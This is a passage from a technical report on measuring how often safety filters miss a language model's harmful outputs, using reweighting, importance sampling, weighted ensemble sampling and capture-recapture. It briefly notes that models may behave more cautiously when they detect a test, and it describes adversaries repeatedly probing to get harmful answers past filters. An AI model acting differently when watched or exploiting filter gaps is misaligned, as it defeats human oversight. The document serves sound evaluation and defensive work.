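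Williams and colleagues give both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4, which shows how far the two can differ.

| Kind of content | Unsafe responses to challenging prompts | Unsafe responses in real use, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

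If the test had equal numbers of prompts in each category, it would produce about 2.5 violence failures for every sexual-content failure, but in real use sexual-content failures outnumber violence failures by eight to one. Failures on extremism and non-violent wrongdoing also occur in real use, but the challenging prompts produced none, so they can't be used to estimate how often a filter misses either kind.

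Test prompts may also change how the model behaves. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from standard evaluations. If a model behaves more cautiously when it identifies a conversation as a test, its failures on test prompts may not resemble those in ordinary use.

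### Reweighting by request type

A developer who knows how the test set differs from real use can correct for some of the difference. Suppose the invented model receives 5,000 easy and 5,000 hard harmful requests. It fails on 5 of the easy ones and 500 of the hard ones, so 99% of the failures come from hard requests. The filter misses about 200 of the 505 failures, or 39.6%.

To estimate the miss rate in real use, the developer gives each type of request a weight:

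weight = share of the type among harmful requests in real use / share of the type in the test set

Easy requests make up 90% of harmful requests in use and 50% of the test set, so their weight is 90% / 50%, or 1.8. The weight for hard requests is 10% / 50%, or 0.2. The developer multiplies each group's failures and misses by that group's weight.

| Request type | Failures in test | Missed by filter | Weight | Weighted failures | Weighted misses |
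|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Hard | 500 | 200 | 0.2 | 100 | 40 |
| All | 505 | 200.1 | | 109 | 40.18 |

Dividing 40.18 by 109 gives 37%, the same as the random sample. The correction is small here because most failures in both sets come from hard requests. For the previous section's alternative model, which fails equally often on easy and hard requests, reweighting would lower the estimate from 21% to the true 5.8%.

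To set the weights, a developer needs to estimate how common each type is in real use. They can do this by classifying a sample of requests, which takes far less data than finding a sample of failures.

Reweighting works only if the failures of each type in the test set resemble the failures of that type in real use. It goes wrong when the types are too coarse. Suppose that half of the hard requests in real use are single messages and half develop over long conversations. The model fails on 10% of each, but the filter misses 20% of the failures in single messages and 60% of those in long conversations. These rates average to the 40% miss rate for hard requests.

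Test writers find single messages easier to produce, so 4,500 of their 5,000 hard requests are single messages and the rest are long conversations. The model fails on 450 single messages and 50 long conversations, and the filter misses 90 + 30 = 120 of these 500 failures, or 24%. Reweighting by easy and hard gives (0.18 + 24) / 109, or 22%, well below the true 37%. The developer could not detect this error from the calculation. Weighting easy requests, hard single messages and hard long conversations separately brings the estimate back to 37%.

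A developer can split each type by another feature, such as conversation length or language, and see whether the filter's miss rate changes. This won't catch every difference. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. Two requests on the same topic may therefore belong in different types for reasons nobody has thought to record. Splitting types more finely also leaves fewer failures in each. Weighting can't correct for a type that is missing from the test set.

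### Red teams, incident records and stand-in models

Red-teamers are people, or automated systems, who try to make a model fail. Their findings reflect what they tried and for how long, and the miss rate depends heavily on whether the filter was on. If they attacked the whole system, every success got past the filter, so the miss rate is 100% by construction. If they attacked the model alone, as in the jailbreak tests that OpenAI reports for Astra, they had no reason to hide anything from the filter, so the miss rate on those findings may be too low for an attacker who has to get past both the model and the filter. Red-teamers also reuse whatever works, so a hundred findings can be variations on one idea.

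As noted in the previous section, user reports and incident records also contain too many outputs that a filter passed. People who asked for something harmful and received it have little reason to report it, so complaints over-represent outputs that offended or misled someone. Public records are even more selective. In almost 90% of the incidents that Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed, the main harm was damage to the deployer's reputation, which they think partly reflects their reliance on public reports. Such records are most useful for finding kinds of failure that a test set lacks.

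A less restricted version of the model can serve as a stand-in and supply many harmful outputs, but these follow the stand-in's distribution of failures, not the target model's. If the stand-in's answers are more explicit, the miss rate can look too low even after reweighting by request type, as in the previous section's example of a model without refusal training. Angell and colleagues correct for the difference with a form of importance sampling, weighting each output by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the stand-in.

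### Ordinary use and people who search for gaps

Most users never try to get around a filter, but a few persistent people who do can change the miss rate for a whole service. Suppose one person finds a kind of request that the invented model always answers harmfully and the filter always misses, and sends it 100 times. The service now has 209 failures and about 140 misses, so its miss rate rises from 37% to 67%, although almost nothing has changed for other users. A developer who separates ordinary use from attempts to get around the filter can report a miss rate for each.

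Ordinary use provides a population of requests to sample from, even if that population changes over time. People who search for gaps in the filter choose each request after seeing what the last one achieved, and they move on when a developer closes a gap. Their requests have no fixed distribution, so an estimate for them holds only for a specified adversary and amount of effort. The specification should include what the adversary knows about the filter, whether they can see its verdicts and how many attempts they get.

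Automating the adversary is one way to hold it constant. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous substances. These requests can represent an adversary who sends many similar, independent requests and learns nothing from the answers. The paper's forecasts assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that beta-test data can partly correct a mismatch, but not one that develops over time.

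Other developers report how much effort went into the attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming against their newer system. For Astra, OpenAI used attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and reported results by the number of attempts. When an attacker has ten attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

An adversary who makes more attempts is more likely to get a harmful answer past the filter, even without learning anything from earlier attempts. In the invented example, a hard request has a 10% chance of a harmful answer and the filter misses 40% of those answers, so each attempt has a 4% chance of success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. That is 34% for ten attempts and 87% for fifty, while the filter's miss rate on hard requests stays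 at 40%.

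## Sampling failures that are too rare to wait for

A developer can choose the right requests and still collect too few failures, because a model's answers to the same request vary. To measure how much a single answer misses, Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, with no jailbreak added. Each model answered every query once using the most likely token at each step, then 10,000 more times with ordinary random sampling.

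| Model | Queries with a harmful single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per query, Llama-3.1-8B failed five times and Olmo once, far too few failures to estimate a filter's miss rate. One answer per query was also a poor guide to which model was safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer queries than Qwen at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per query.

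The automatic judge may account for part of the increase. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never failed would still appear to fail at least once on 63% of the queries. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers. The percentages also measure the share of queries with at least one failure, so a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts counts as much as one that fails half the time. A query that fails so rarely adds little to a service's failures unless users send a great many like it.

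Generating 10,000 answers to each of 313 queries produces more than three million answers per model, and a grader has to judge them all. Importance sampling can provide similar information from far fewer answers.

### How importance sampling works

The idea is to draw answers from a second model that fails more often, and then weight each answer to undo the change. Take one fixed request. Let p(x) be the probability that the guarded model writes the answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The chance that the model fails on this request is

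P(fail) = sum over all x of p(x) × h(x)

Plain sampling estimates the failure rate by drawing answers from the target distribution, p, and counting the harmful ones. If the model fails once in 10,000 attempts, finding one failure takes about 10,000 answers.

Now let q(x) be the probability that the second model, called the proposal, writes the same answer. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

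P(fail) = sum over all x of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of w(x) × h(x) over answers drawn from q, where w(x) = p(x) / q(x) is the answer's weight. A tester can therefore draw n answers from the proposal and calculate

estimated P(fail) = (1/n) × sum of wᵢ × hᵢ

If the proposal generates some answer 100 times as often as the guarded model does, each copy counts as a hundredth of an answer. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. Language models suit the method because they give a probability for every token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer.

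The proposal must give a probability q(x) above zero to every harmful output x that the guarded model could write. If the proposal never produces a certain kind of harmful answer, the estimate omits it, however many samples the tester draws.

The best possible proposal q is proportional to p(x) × h(x). It produces only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the guarded model does. Every weight then equals P(fail), so a single answer would give P(fail) exactly. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because that requires knowing P(fail) in advance, but a good proposal should resemble it. This ideal q is also the guarded model's failure distribution for that request, so the share of its answers that a filter passes would be the own-failure miss rate.

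*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of the estimate into two parts that show how a real proposal falls short of the ideal. One part is large when the proposal rarely fails, and the other is large when the harmful answers have very unequal weights. Altering a model more strongly makes it fail more often but also moves its answers further from the original model's, so reducing the first part can increase the second.

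Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the guarded model altered to fail more often. They use a tenth of the queries to choose how strongly to alter the model, and they can mix some of the original model's probabilities back in at each token so that every answer the original could write remains possible. Most of their estimates from 1,000 answers per query by the altered model were close to those from 10,000 answers by the original. Across their tests, they report matching plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. In another test, on flattery and made-up facts, the advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

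The comparison with plain sampling doesn't show that the method works for much rarer failures. When the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, ten thousand plain samples contain only about one failure on average, and the comparison left out queries for which plain sampling found none. Some of the reported estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and the experiment doesn't test whether those are accurate.

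### From failure probability to miss rate

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model fails but do not test a filter. The estimator below is derived from their method but is not a result in their paper.

Let m(x) be 1 if the filter passes x and 0 if it blocks it. For one request, the own-failure miss rate can then be written as

miss rate = [sum of p(x) × h(x) × m(x)] / [sum of p(x) × h(x)]

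Importance sampling can estimate the top and the bottom from the same answers. Both estimates contain the factor 1/n, which cancels and leaves

estimated miss rate = [sum of wᵢ × hᵢ × mᵢ] / [sum of wᵢ × hᵢ]

This is the weighted share of failures that the filter passes. A ratio of two unbiased estimates is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the sample grows. The weights depend only on the two models, so they stay the same for any filter or threshold.

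Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tester draws six answers to one request from an altered model, and five are harmful. The altered model tends to write blunt instructions, which the filter recognises easily, while the guarded model's own harmful answers are more often hedged.

| Answer | How often the altered model writes it, relative to the guarded model | Weight | Harmful? | Filter |
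|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blunt instructions | 1,000 times | 0.001 | Yes | Blocks |
| 2. Blunt instructions | 500 times | 0.002 | Yes | Blocks |
| 3. Blunt instructions | 500 times | 0.002 | Yes | Blocks |
| 4. Partly hedged | 200 times | 0.005 | Yes | Blocks |
| 5. Heavily hedged | 100 times | 0.010 | Yes | Passes |
| 6. Refusal | one sixth | 6 | No | Passes |

The filter passes one of the five harmful answers, so the unweighted miss rate is 20%. The weights of the harmful answers add up to 0.020, and the missed answer accounts for 0.010 of that, so the weighted miss rate is 50%. The same weights give a probability of 0.020 / 6, or about 0.33%, that an answer is harmful, so plain sampling would need about 1,500 answers to find five harmful ones.

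Five weighted failures carry less information than five equally weighted ones. The effective sample size expresses how much less:

effective sample size = (sum of wᵢ × hᵢ)² / sum of (wᵢ × hᵢ)²

Here it is 0.0004 / 0.000134, or about 3. A miss rate based on three failures is still nearly useless. A real test would need many more failures, but the calculation would be the same.

To get a miss rate for a whole service, the developer should estimate the two probabilities for each request, multiply both by that request's share of real use, add up each one over all requests, and then divide one total by the other. Averaging the miss rates of individual requests would treat a request that almost never causes a failure like one that often does. For the invented service, it would give the benchmark's 5.8% instead of 37%. If the requests come from a test set with the wrong mix, the developer should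 also multiply the answer weights by the request weights from the previous section.

Rewording a request can greatly change its failure probability, so it helps to cover many wordings as well as many answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's failure probability at about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewrites.

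The best proposal for estimating a miss rate differs from the best one for estimating a failure probability. By the standard variance formula for ratios, the best proposal for a miss rate would produce missed and caught failures equally often. If the true miss rate is 37%, this takes only about 7% fewer samples than drawing failures in their natural proportions. If the true rate is 2%, it takes about one-thirteenth as many, because natural proportions give so few misses. Building such a proposal would mean taking the filter into account when altering the model, and the importance weights would matter even more.

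### Improving the proposal in rounds

Angell and colleagues need some examples of harmful behaviour to build and tune their altered model, and these may be hard to find for very rare failures. Yang and colleagues start without any. Their method samples from the current proposal, adjusts the proposal to make the event more likely, and repeats, for 300 rounds in their main tests. A substitute signal, such as the probability of a word that the event requires, guides the search before the event has occurred. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model, and the method tightens the penalty when the weights become too unequal.

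They tested it on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the events required a particular token to appear in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Others required several tokens, or a score above a threshold on a simple profanity classifier. None of these events closely resembles harmful advice, but the researchers chose token events because they could calculate accurate reference probabilities for them, down to about one in a billion. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so each text contributes to the reference value even if the chosen token never appears.

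A method succeeded if 95% of its repeated estimates fell within a factor of ten of the reference. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples to meet this standard, and plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training each proposal took another 38,400 samples. With training included, the method was still more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events this rare.

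The trained proposal loses its advantage when the event is common. For three words appearing in a set order, it took about 60 times as much total compute as plain sampling when the event's probability was 0.26%. The two methods broke even somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000, and at about 1 in 800,000 the trained proposal took 35 times less compute. The invented service's model fails once in 1,000 attempts even on easy harmful requests, so its developer would do better to generate more answers from the original model. A method like this is useful for models that fail much less often.

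A factor of ten is also a loose standard. It may be enough to tell whether a failure is likely to occur once a day or once a year, but it is much too wide for a miss rate, where the difference between 5% and 50% decides whether a filter is useful. Some of the error could cancel in the ratio, since the same answers appear in the numerator and denominator. Yang and colleagues did not test a filter, so their results don't show how much would cancel.

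### Splitting promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from molecular simulation that doesn't require building a second model. The method samples every token from the original model but devotes more computation to answers that seem to be heading towards harm.

Suppose the tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pauses after a few tokens. Ninety-eight look like the start of a refusal and two look like the start of compliance. The method splits the next 100 continuations equally between the two groups. It keeps 50 of the refusals, which now share a weight of 0.98, and copies the two compliant openings until there are 50 in total, which share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. The original model then continues all 100. If ten of the compliant copies end up harmful and none of the refusals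 do, the estimated failure probability is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. At that rate, plain sampling would find a failure in fewer than half of batches of 100.

The full method repeats this step at several points in the answer. Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, though bad groups make it noisier. The miss-rate formula above applies to the final weights, so if the filter passes four of the ten harmful answers in the example, the estimated miss rate is 40%. But all ten came from at most two openings, and a filter might judge them alike, so they provide less evidence than ten independent failures.

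Liu and colleagues tried several ways of forming the groups. Their preferred version first groups answers by the model's internal representations and switches to a harm classifier later, because the classifier's output isn't very informative when an answer is only a few words long. They first tested it on a small model trained on children's stories, estimating how often the model would continue a harmless opening with a toxic story. For one opening, the best of the versions they highlight was about 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling, while using the classifier throughout was less efficient than plain sampling.

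On this opening, their method's average estimate was within a few per cent of the reference value, while their run of Angell and colleagues' method was off by 35%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the reference value is uncertain. It came from about a million plain samples with a toxic-story rate of 1.24 in 100,000, so only about 13 stories were toxic and the standard error was 28%. Estimates from individual runs also varied by more than the quantity being estimated.

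The second test used StrongREJECT queries and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per method and 10,000 plain samples as the reference.

| Kind of request | Reference failure rate | Weighted ensemble | Altered-model method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

Weighted ensemble sampling came closest in all three. For disinformation, though, 1,024 plain samples would contain about 27 failures and give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, roughly the spread Liu and colleagues report for their own method over five runs. Failures in the first two rows are common enough that a developer gains little from either method.

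Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in the story task, which made the event more than six times as common, and reused the old samples. The weighted ensemble versions that used internal representations stayed within about 2% of the new reference value. The altered-model method underestimated it by 58%, because a model tuned to the old definition seldom writes the answers that only the new one counts as harmful. A developer who expects to add categories to a harm policy could therefore relabel one set of weighted ensemble samples and recalculate the filter's miss rate.

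### Rare inputs

All of these methods fix the request and let the answer vary. Earlier work considered the opposite case, where the model always gives the same answer to a given input and the rare event is an unusual input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied very small models with one, two or four layers. They drew inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and random English words, and asked how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token.

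Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequencies, and chose 256 tokens per input distribution with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then had a budget of only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually miss the token. Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling that used the model's gradients to search for inputs that produce the token. Two others, which the paper calls activation extrapolation, worked without searching for such inputs. They fitted a distribution to the model's internal values or output scores on ordinary inputs and estimated how much of it lay in the region where the model would produce the token.

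Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The better extrapolation method also beat plain sampling, but the simpler one barely did. The results were similar on the four distributions that the researchers held back while developing the methods. Wu and Hilton point out two main limits. The tokens in each input were independent of one another, unlike those in real requests, and the rare output was always a single token, which an ordinary word filter could block.

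Extrapolation remains of interest because a search for harmful inputs can fail even when such inputs exist. But it has a serious drawback for estimating a filter's miss rate, because it estimates how often the model fails without producing any failures to test the filter on. A developer could use it to estimate P(fail) but would need examples from another source to estimate the second factor in the residual rate, the filter's miss rate on those failures.

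### Testing the estimators

Squared error is a poor way to compare methods for estimating the probability of rare events, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event gets an almost perfect score. Wu and Hilton instead use the score r − ln r − 1, where r is the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. This score is zero for a correct estimate and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4.

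This score is undefined when the estimate is zero, which happens whenever importance sampling finds no examples. Wu and Hilton avoided this by using the true probabilities to fit an adjustment to each method's estimates, but nobody estimating a real failure rate knows the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that needs no such adjustment:

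loss = integral, from the true probability to the estimate, of (t − true probability) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalises both about equally, and higher values penalise underestimates more. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives the score that Wu and Hilton used, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a method does best on average by reporting its actual estimate.

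They applied the score to the same small models and added an estimator that moves gradually through the space of internal values towards the rare event. At α = 1.5, the new estimator scored better than every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the better extrapolation method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, that extrapolation method scored best because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods that had done best in the earlier study often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so their lead in that study seems to have depended partly on the adjustment.

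A developer auditing catastrophic failures might accept an estimator that tends to overestimate, but comparing two filters requires one with little bias in either direction. Like the extrapolation methods, Parulekar and Liu's estimator produces internal values and no text, so it can't provide failures to test a filter on.

### How the estimates go wrong

The most dangerous error comes from failures that the proposal rarely produces. Suppose the tester in the six-answer example draws a seventh, a subtle harmful answer that the altered model writes only ten times as often as the guarded model, so its weight is 0.1. If the filter passes it, the estimated miss rate jumps from 50% to 92% and the effective sample size falls from 3 to 1.4, though the first six answers gave no sign of the problem.

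Yang and colleagues make the same point about effective sample size in general. It measures how unequal the observed weights are, so it can be high simply because the sample contains none of the badly covered failures. With a filter, the missing failures could well be the subtle ones it would have passed. A tester can look for this by repeating the estimate with a differently altered model, or by comparing it with plain sampling on requests where the guarded model fails often enough for plain sampling to work. Agreement is reassuring, but two altered models may both undersample the same failures.

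Weights also become unstable as answers get longer, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If every ratio is 2% too high, the weight is 2.7 times too high after 50 tokens and about 20,000 times too high after 500. In practice the ratios vary in both directions, but the weights still spread out quickly, and a few answers can end up with nearly all the weight. One remedy is to let the original model finish an answer that the altered model has begun, since every token from the original has a ratio of 1. The tests by Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues leave long chains of reasoning and multi-turn conversations to future work. Failures by agents may take thousands of tokens to unfold, so their rate is even harder to estimate this way.

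Importance sampling also requires the probability of each answer under both models. A developer has these for its own model, but an outside tester who sees only the text usually doesn't. The method of Angell and colleagues also needs access to the model's weights. The probabilities must match the sampling settings of the live service. If the service never samples very unlikely tokens, an answer that contains one has a true probability of zero and should get a weight of zero. Weighted ensemble sampling needs no token probabilities, and its simplest version groups partial answers by a harm score alone. In the StrongREJECT test, that version had errors of 32% to 61%, compared with 14% to 26% for the version that used internal representations. Weighted ensemble sampling also needs a way to make the model continue a half-written answer, which a service that returns only complete answers doesn't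 provide.

Grading mistakes can distort estimates more here than in a plain sample. In the six-answer example, the refusal has a weight of 6 because the guarded model writes it much more often than the altered model does. If the grader marks that one refusal as harmful, the estimated failure probability rises from 0.33% to about 100%. Because the filter correctly passed the refusal, the mistake also counts as a miss, and the estimated miss rate rises from 50% to 99.8%. Real samples are larger, but ordinary harmless answers tend to carry the largest weights in any sample from an altered model, so even a grader that is rarely wrong can ruin an estimate. The tester can limit this error with little effort by having a person check the highest-weight answers among those marked harmful.

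## Deciding which outputs are harmful, including those nobody flagged

A miss triggers no alert and enters no review queue, because the filter didn't flag it. To count misses, someone has to search the outputs the filter passed, nearly all of them harmless, and correctly judge which are harmful. A mistake in either step can change the estimated miss rate by tens of percentage points.

### When reviewers read only flagged outputs

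Suppose the filter in the invented example also raises 1,000 false alarms, so that it flags 1,069 of the million outputs. Reviewers read all 1,069 and confirm that 69 are harmful. If they read nothing else, they will never see the 40 harmful outputs that the filter passed, and the filter will appear to catch everything.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects which patients get the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so researchers know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, warns that a test's sensitivity (the share of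 diseased patients it detects) looks too high if only patients with a positive result get the definitive examination. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, so it looks too low.

Social media companies have published a figure with the same flaw. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines it as the percentage of content the company acted on that it found before users reported it. A harmful post that neither the company nor any user found isn't counted. If users of the invented service report 5 of the 40 failures that reach them, the service's proactive rate is 69 / (69 + 5), or 93%, although the filter catches only 63% of failures. If users stopped reporting, the rate would rise to 100%. Meta complained that people were misreading the figure, and its *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) explains that the rate covers only the content the company removes.

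Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, describe how a platform could estimate its recall (also called sensitivity), the share of violations it acts on. Some platforms already publish prevalence, the share of all content that breaks the rules, which they estimate by labelling a sample of what users see. Multiplying prevalence by the total amount of content gives the number of violations, and dividing the violations the platform acted on by that number gives its recall. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read it as precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall, because otherwise each platform can choose whichever measure makes it look best.

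### Sampling both groups

The standard remedy is to check a random sample of the passed outputs as well as the flagged ones, and then scale each result up to the size of its group. If the filter flags N_f outputs, of which a share a is truly harmful, and passes N_u outputs, of which a share e is harmful, then

miss rate = (N_u × e) / (N_u × e + N_f × a)

The top is the estimated number of misses, and the bottom adds the failures that the filter caught.

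Cronin and Vickers work through a hypothetical cancer-screening programme in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Seventy-five of the 100 agree to a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of them have cancer. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. Scaling up to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the scan missed 50 of 117, or 43%.

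The estimate depends heavily on those five patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected miss rate would have been 23%, and with one, 13%. Cronin and Vickers also found a published study of a test for human papillomavirus that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and they calculated that a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

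Harmful outputs are far rarer than the cancers in that example. The invented filter passes 998,931 outputs, of which 40 are harmful, so e is about 0.004%. A random check of 10,000 passed outputs would find 0.4 misses on average.

| Misses found in 10,000 checks | Chance of this result | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 74% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 81% or more |

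If reviewers read 10,000 outputs, no possible result comes close to the true 37%. Most likely, they will find nothing and conclude that the filter is perfect. They would have to read about 250,000 outputs to find even ten misses.

The formula also assumes that only the filter's verdict influences which outputs get checked. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 passed outputs because users complained about them, and find five misses. Treating those outputs as a random sample gives e = 0.5%, which implies nearly 5,000 misses and a miss rate of 99%. Newer corrections, including the resampling methods in Arifin and Yusof (2025), *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, make a similar assumption. A developer can satisfy it by choosing the outputs at random, which a hospital can't do when choosing patients for biopsies.

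### Searching where misses are more likely

A random sample can give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system is more likely to select content that has more views or a higher risk score from the company's safety models. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, as importance sampling does for a model's answers. The risk score only affects which items get checked, not how they are labeled. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that even the safest-looking items can be selected.

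A developer could use the filter's own score in this way, checking more of the outputs that scored close to the threshold. This finds near misses, but not harmful outputs that the filter scored as clearly harmless. A second detector may find some of those, particularly if it has more information than the filter, such as the original request, or more computing time. Wei and colleagues tested a simpler version in simulation, using a trained classifier to divide content into groups and sampling each group separately. They found that estimating recall this way took much less work.

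Suppose a second detector marks 10,000 of the invented filter's passed outputs as suspicious, and these include 30 of the 40 misses. Reviewers read 5,000 of the suspicious outputs and 5,000 of the rest. In the suspicious group they find about 15 misses, and each counts as two because they read half the group. In the rest they will usually find none, because only 10 misses remain among 988,931 outputs. The estimate is then 30 / (30 + 69), or 30%. This is much closer to the true rate of 37% than the estimate from a plain random sample of the same size, which would probably be 0%.

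About one time in twenty, however, reviewers will find a miss in the large group. That one miss stands for 198, so the estimate jumps to 77%. These occasional high results balance the usual low ones over many repetitions, but a developer who runs the check once will probably get a figure that is too low. Reading more of the suspicious outputs doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from failures that neither detector suspected.

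When there are several detectors, the correction has to treat each combination of their results as a separate group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the medical version, in which who gets the definitive examination depends on the combined results of three screening tests.

Verification bias disappears if a grader labels every output before the filter runs, as in the "generate first" procedure. Labeling everything is practical for test prompts and altered models, which produce many failures, but rarely for ordinary traffic.

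### Capture-recapture

Another way to estimate the total number of failures is to compare what two detectors found. Biologists use this method to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

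For a filter, the first catch could be the failures it flags and the second could be those that users report. Suppose the filter runs in logging mode, so that users see everything. It flags 69 failures, users report 20, and 15 appear on both lists. Then

estimated total = 69 × 20 / 15 = 92

The filter caught 15 of the 20 failures that users reported, so its estimated miss rate is 25%. There were actually 109 failures, and the filter missed 37% of them.

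The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that failures on one list are no more likely than other failures to be on the second. In practice, the same cases tend to be easy for both detectors. Suppose users report all nine failures on easy requests, where the harm is obvious, and 11 of the 100 failures on hard requests. The filter catches nearly all of the nine and about 60% of the 11, so the overlap is about 15. The users and the filter don't influence each other, and among hard failures alone their findings are unrelated. The overlap is too large only because the calculation mixes easy and hard cases.

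The method would work if the developer could separate failures on hard requests from failures on easy ones, but real failures aren't labeled by difficulty. With that separation, the filter catches 60 failures on hard requests, including on average 6.6 of the 11 that users report, so the estimate for hard requests is 60 × 11 / 6.6, or 100. Adding the nine failures on easy requests gives the true total of 109.

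Disease registries have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* says that the doctors who code hospital diagnoses often also report cases to the other registries, so a case that appears in one source is more likely to appear in another. It recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites the stronger view that neither independence nor the related assumption that every case is equally easy to find can be tested directly. Adding a third detector to the filter and user reports would reveal some kinds of dependence, but not a type of failure that all three miss.

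The estimate can also be too high. When the filter is blocking outputs, users can't report the ones it catches, so the lists never overlap and the formula divides by zero. A common small-sample version adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses this version to estimate how many cases two reporting systems missed. With five user reports and no overlap, it gives 70 × 6 / 1 − 1, or 419 failures, nearly four times the true number.

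Capture-recapture is still useful as a lower limit on the miss rate. If a developer has good reason to think both detectors tend to catch the same easy cases, the true rate is probably higher than the estimate. In the example, the developer could conclude that the filter misses at least about a quarter of failures, although an estimate based on 20 reports could be too high or too low by chance.

### False misses

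Having people read many outputs is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the grader. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut their measurement costs to less than a tenth of the cost of human review. A developer could even have a model grade every passed output, removing the need to sample. But when harmful outputs are rare, even a tiny grading error rate is enough to make the estimate badly wrong.

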